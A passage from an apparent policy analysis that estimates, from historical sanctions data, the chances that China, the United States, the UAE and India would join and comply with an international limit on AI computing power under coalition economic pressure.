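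China was the target in four HSE observations with high policy goals. Two cover the Western embargo that began in 1949, one covers Soviet pressure in the 1960s, and one covers American sanctions that began in 1991. None was scored as a success.

The calculation for China relies on a small sample. In the HSE data, sanctions seeking other major policy changes failed against all seven antagonistic targets. A success rate of zero gives odds of zero, and multiplying by later factors cannot raise them. But seven cases are too few to show that the true rate is zero.

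One solution is to add a few imaginary cases that succeed at the average rate. Adding four cases at 30 per cent adds 1.2 successes, which makes the rate 1.2 in 11, or 11 per cent. The larger group of at most 16 cases, which covers both high policy goals and excludes military or covert pressure, fits a purely economic penalty better. Its rate becomes 1.2 in 20, or 6 per cent. The number of imaginary cases is a choice, and with ten instead of four, the larger group's rate would be 12 per cent. The same method would reduce the success rate for friendly targets, which also rests on a few cases, from 56 to 48 per cent.

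Starting from 30 per cent, a rate of 6 per cent corresponds to a factor of about 0.15. The other factors stay at 1. A threat to withhold chips adds little because Washington already withholds most of them. The coalition would include the main chip suppliers, which helps, but China can make some chips itself. The cases behind the 6 per cent already involve demands that targets took very seriously, so reducing the estimate again for high stakes would count them twice.

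The central estimate of China's chance of joining because of the penalty is therefore about 6 per cent. China might also be attracted to a treaty in which the United States accepted the same ceiling, as a fair exchange, but this estimate doesn't cover that possibility.

### The United States facing a coalition of middle powers

The United States held about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance in May 2025, according to Epoch AI, which also estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. It also puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the American share would be about 12 or 13 million. Running together at half their peak rate, that many H100s could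 in principle perform 10^24 operations in less than a minute and a half.

American companies rely on foreign suppliers for new chips, although TSMC now makes some in Arizona. A coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could severely slow American growth, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence and seem unlikely to found one against it.

The European Union, Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea bought about 45 per cent of American goods exports in 2024, but those sales were worth only about 3 per cent of American GDP. These economies often depend much more on the American market. Canada, for example, sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. Washington could retaliate by imposing tariffs, cutting off cloud computing or casting doubt on its military protection.

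Few past cases resemble this one. Morgan and colleagues report that the United States is the most frequent target in TIES, with 103 cases. Nearly half of that dataset, however, consists of trade disputes. HSE records two attempts to win a high policy goal from the United States. The Soviet Union failed to change Western policy in Germany in 1948, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 received a 9, a score that Pape disputes. Hufbauer and colleagues note that senders sometimes coerced economies of similar or larger size when they controlled a strategic commodity, as the Arab oil exporters did. Advanced chips could give a coalition similar power, but only if the countries that make them took part.

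The factor for relations is 1. The United States is friendly with most middle powers, but friends tend to yield partly because they depend on the sender, and that dependence is missing here. The threat factor is also 1, since a coalition with a fifth of the world economy would struggle to make its threat believable. The coalition factor is 0.58, which corresponds to the earlier fall from 30 to 20 per cent when an outsider can replace the missing chips.

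The largest adjustment is for the stakes, because stopping alone would mean giving up a lead that the government may expect to become decisive. If a modest demand multiplies the odds by four, it seems reasonable to divide them by four for a demand this large, though no dataset supplies that figure. The odds are then 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.25 = 0.06, or a chance of about 6 per cent.

The United States might also join for reasons of its own. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and The National expects them to push for tighter AI regulation. In HSE, senders at least partly reached high policy goals in 27 of 62 cases, or 44 per cent. A forecaster estimating whether a state will join for any reason can start from that rate, which would raise the American estimate from 6 to 10 per cent.

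### The estimates and what moves them

The table shows illustrative chances over about five years. The low and high estimates for joining vary only the starting rate, so the true uncertainty is wider than the range between them.

| Holdout | Joining: low | Joining: central | Joining: high | Compliance: low | Compliance: central | Compliance: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22% | 66% | 74% | 8% | 38% | 57% |
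| India | 6% | 32% | 41% | 2% | 19% | 32% |
| China | 1% | 6% | 12% | under 1% | under 5% | 9% |
| United States | 1% | 6% | 11% | under 1% | under 5% | 9% |

The next table changes one other assumption at a time and recalculates the central estimate for joining.

| Holdout | Changed assumption | Joining becomes |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Washington grants exceptions, or an outsider supplies the chips (coalition factor 0.58) | 47% |
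| United Arab Emirates | Friendly relations count in full (factor 2.9) | 77% |
| India | Its government treats AI mainly as a military asset (relations factor 0.43) | 17% |
| India | China joins the coalition (coalition factor 1.26) | 43% |
| China | Ten imaginary cases instead of four | 12% |
| China | The earlier estimate for an adversary, which includes cases with military force | 23% |
| United States | The main chip suppliers join the coalition (coalition factor 1.26) | 12% |
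| United States | Its government no longer expects a decisive advantage (stakes factor 1) | 20% |

The military estimate for India uses the HSE cases with neutral targets, where sanctions impaired military potential in 1 of 10. Adding the same four imaginary cases gives 16 per cent, which corresponds to the factor of 0.43.

For the Emirates and India, the choice of starting rate affects the estimate more than any of these changes. A forecaster who accepts Pape's test would expect both to stay outside the limit, however well the coalition was designed. Of the factors a coalition could influence, the most important for the Emirates is whether Washington enforces the penalty against a partner it needs.

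The estimate for China depends mostly on how much weight to give a short run of failures, and on whether the threat of force is part of the policy. The estimate for the United States depends mostly on what its government thinks it could win. Bringing in the chip suppliers and removing the expectation of a decisive advantage would together raise the American estimate to about 35 per cent, much more than either change would alone.

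The four estimates can't be multiplied to find the probability that everyone joins, because each assumes a different coalition. The United States leads the penalty in one example and defies it in another. The estimates for the Emirates and India both assume that the United States has accepted the limit and is enforcing it, so they would change if it stayed out.
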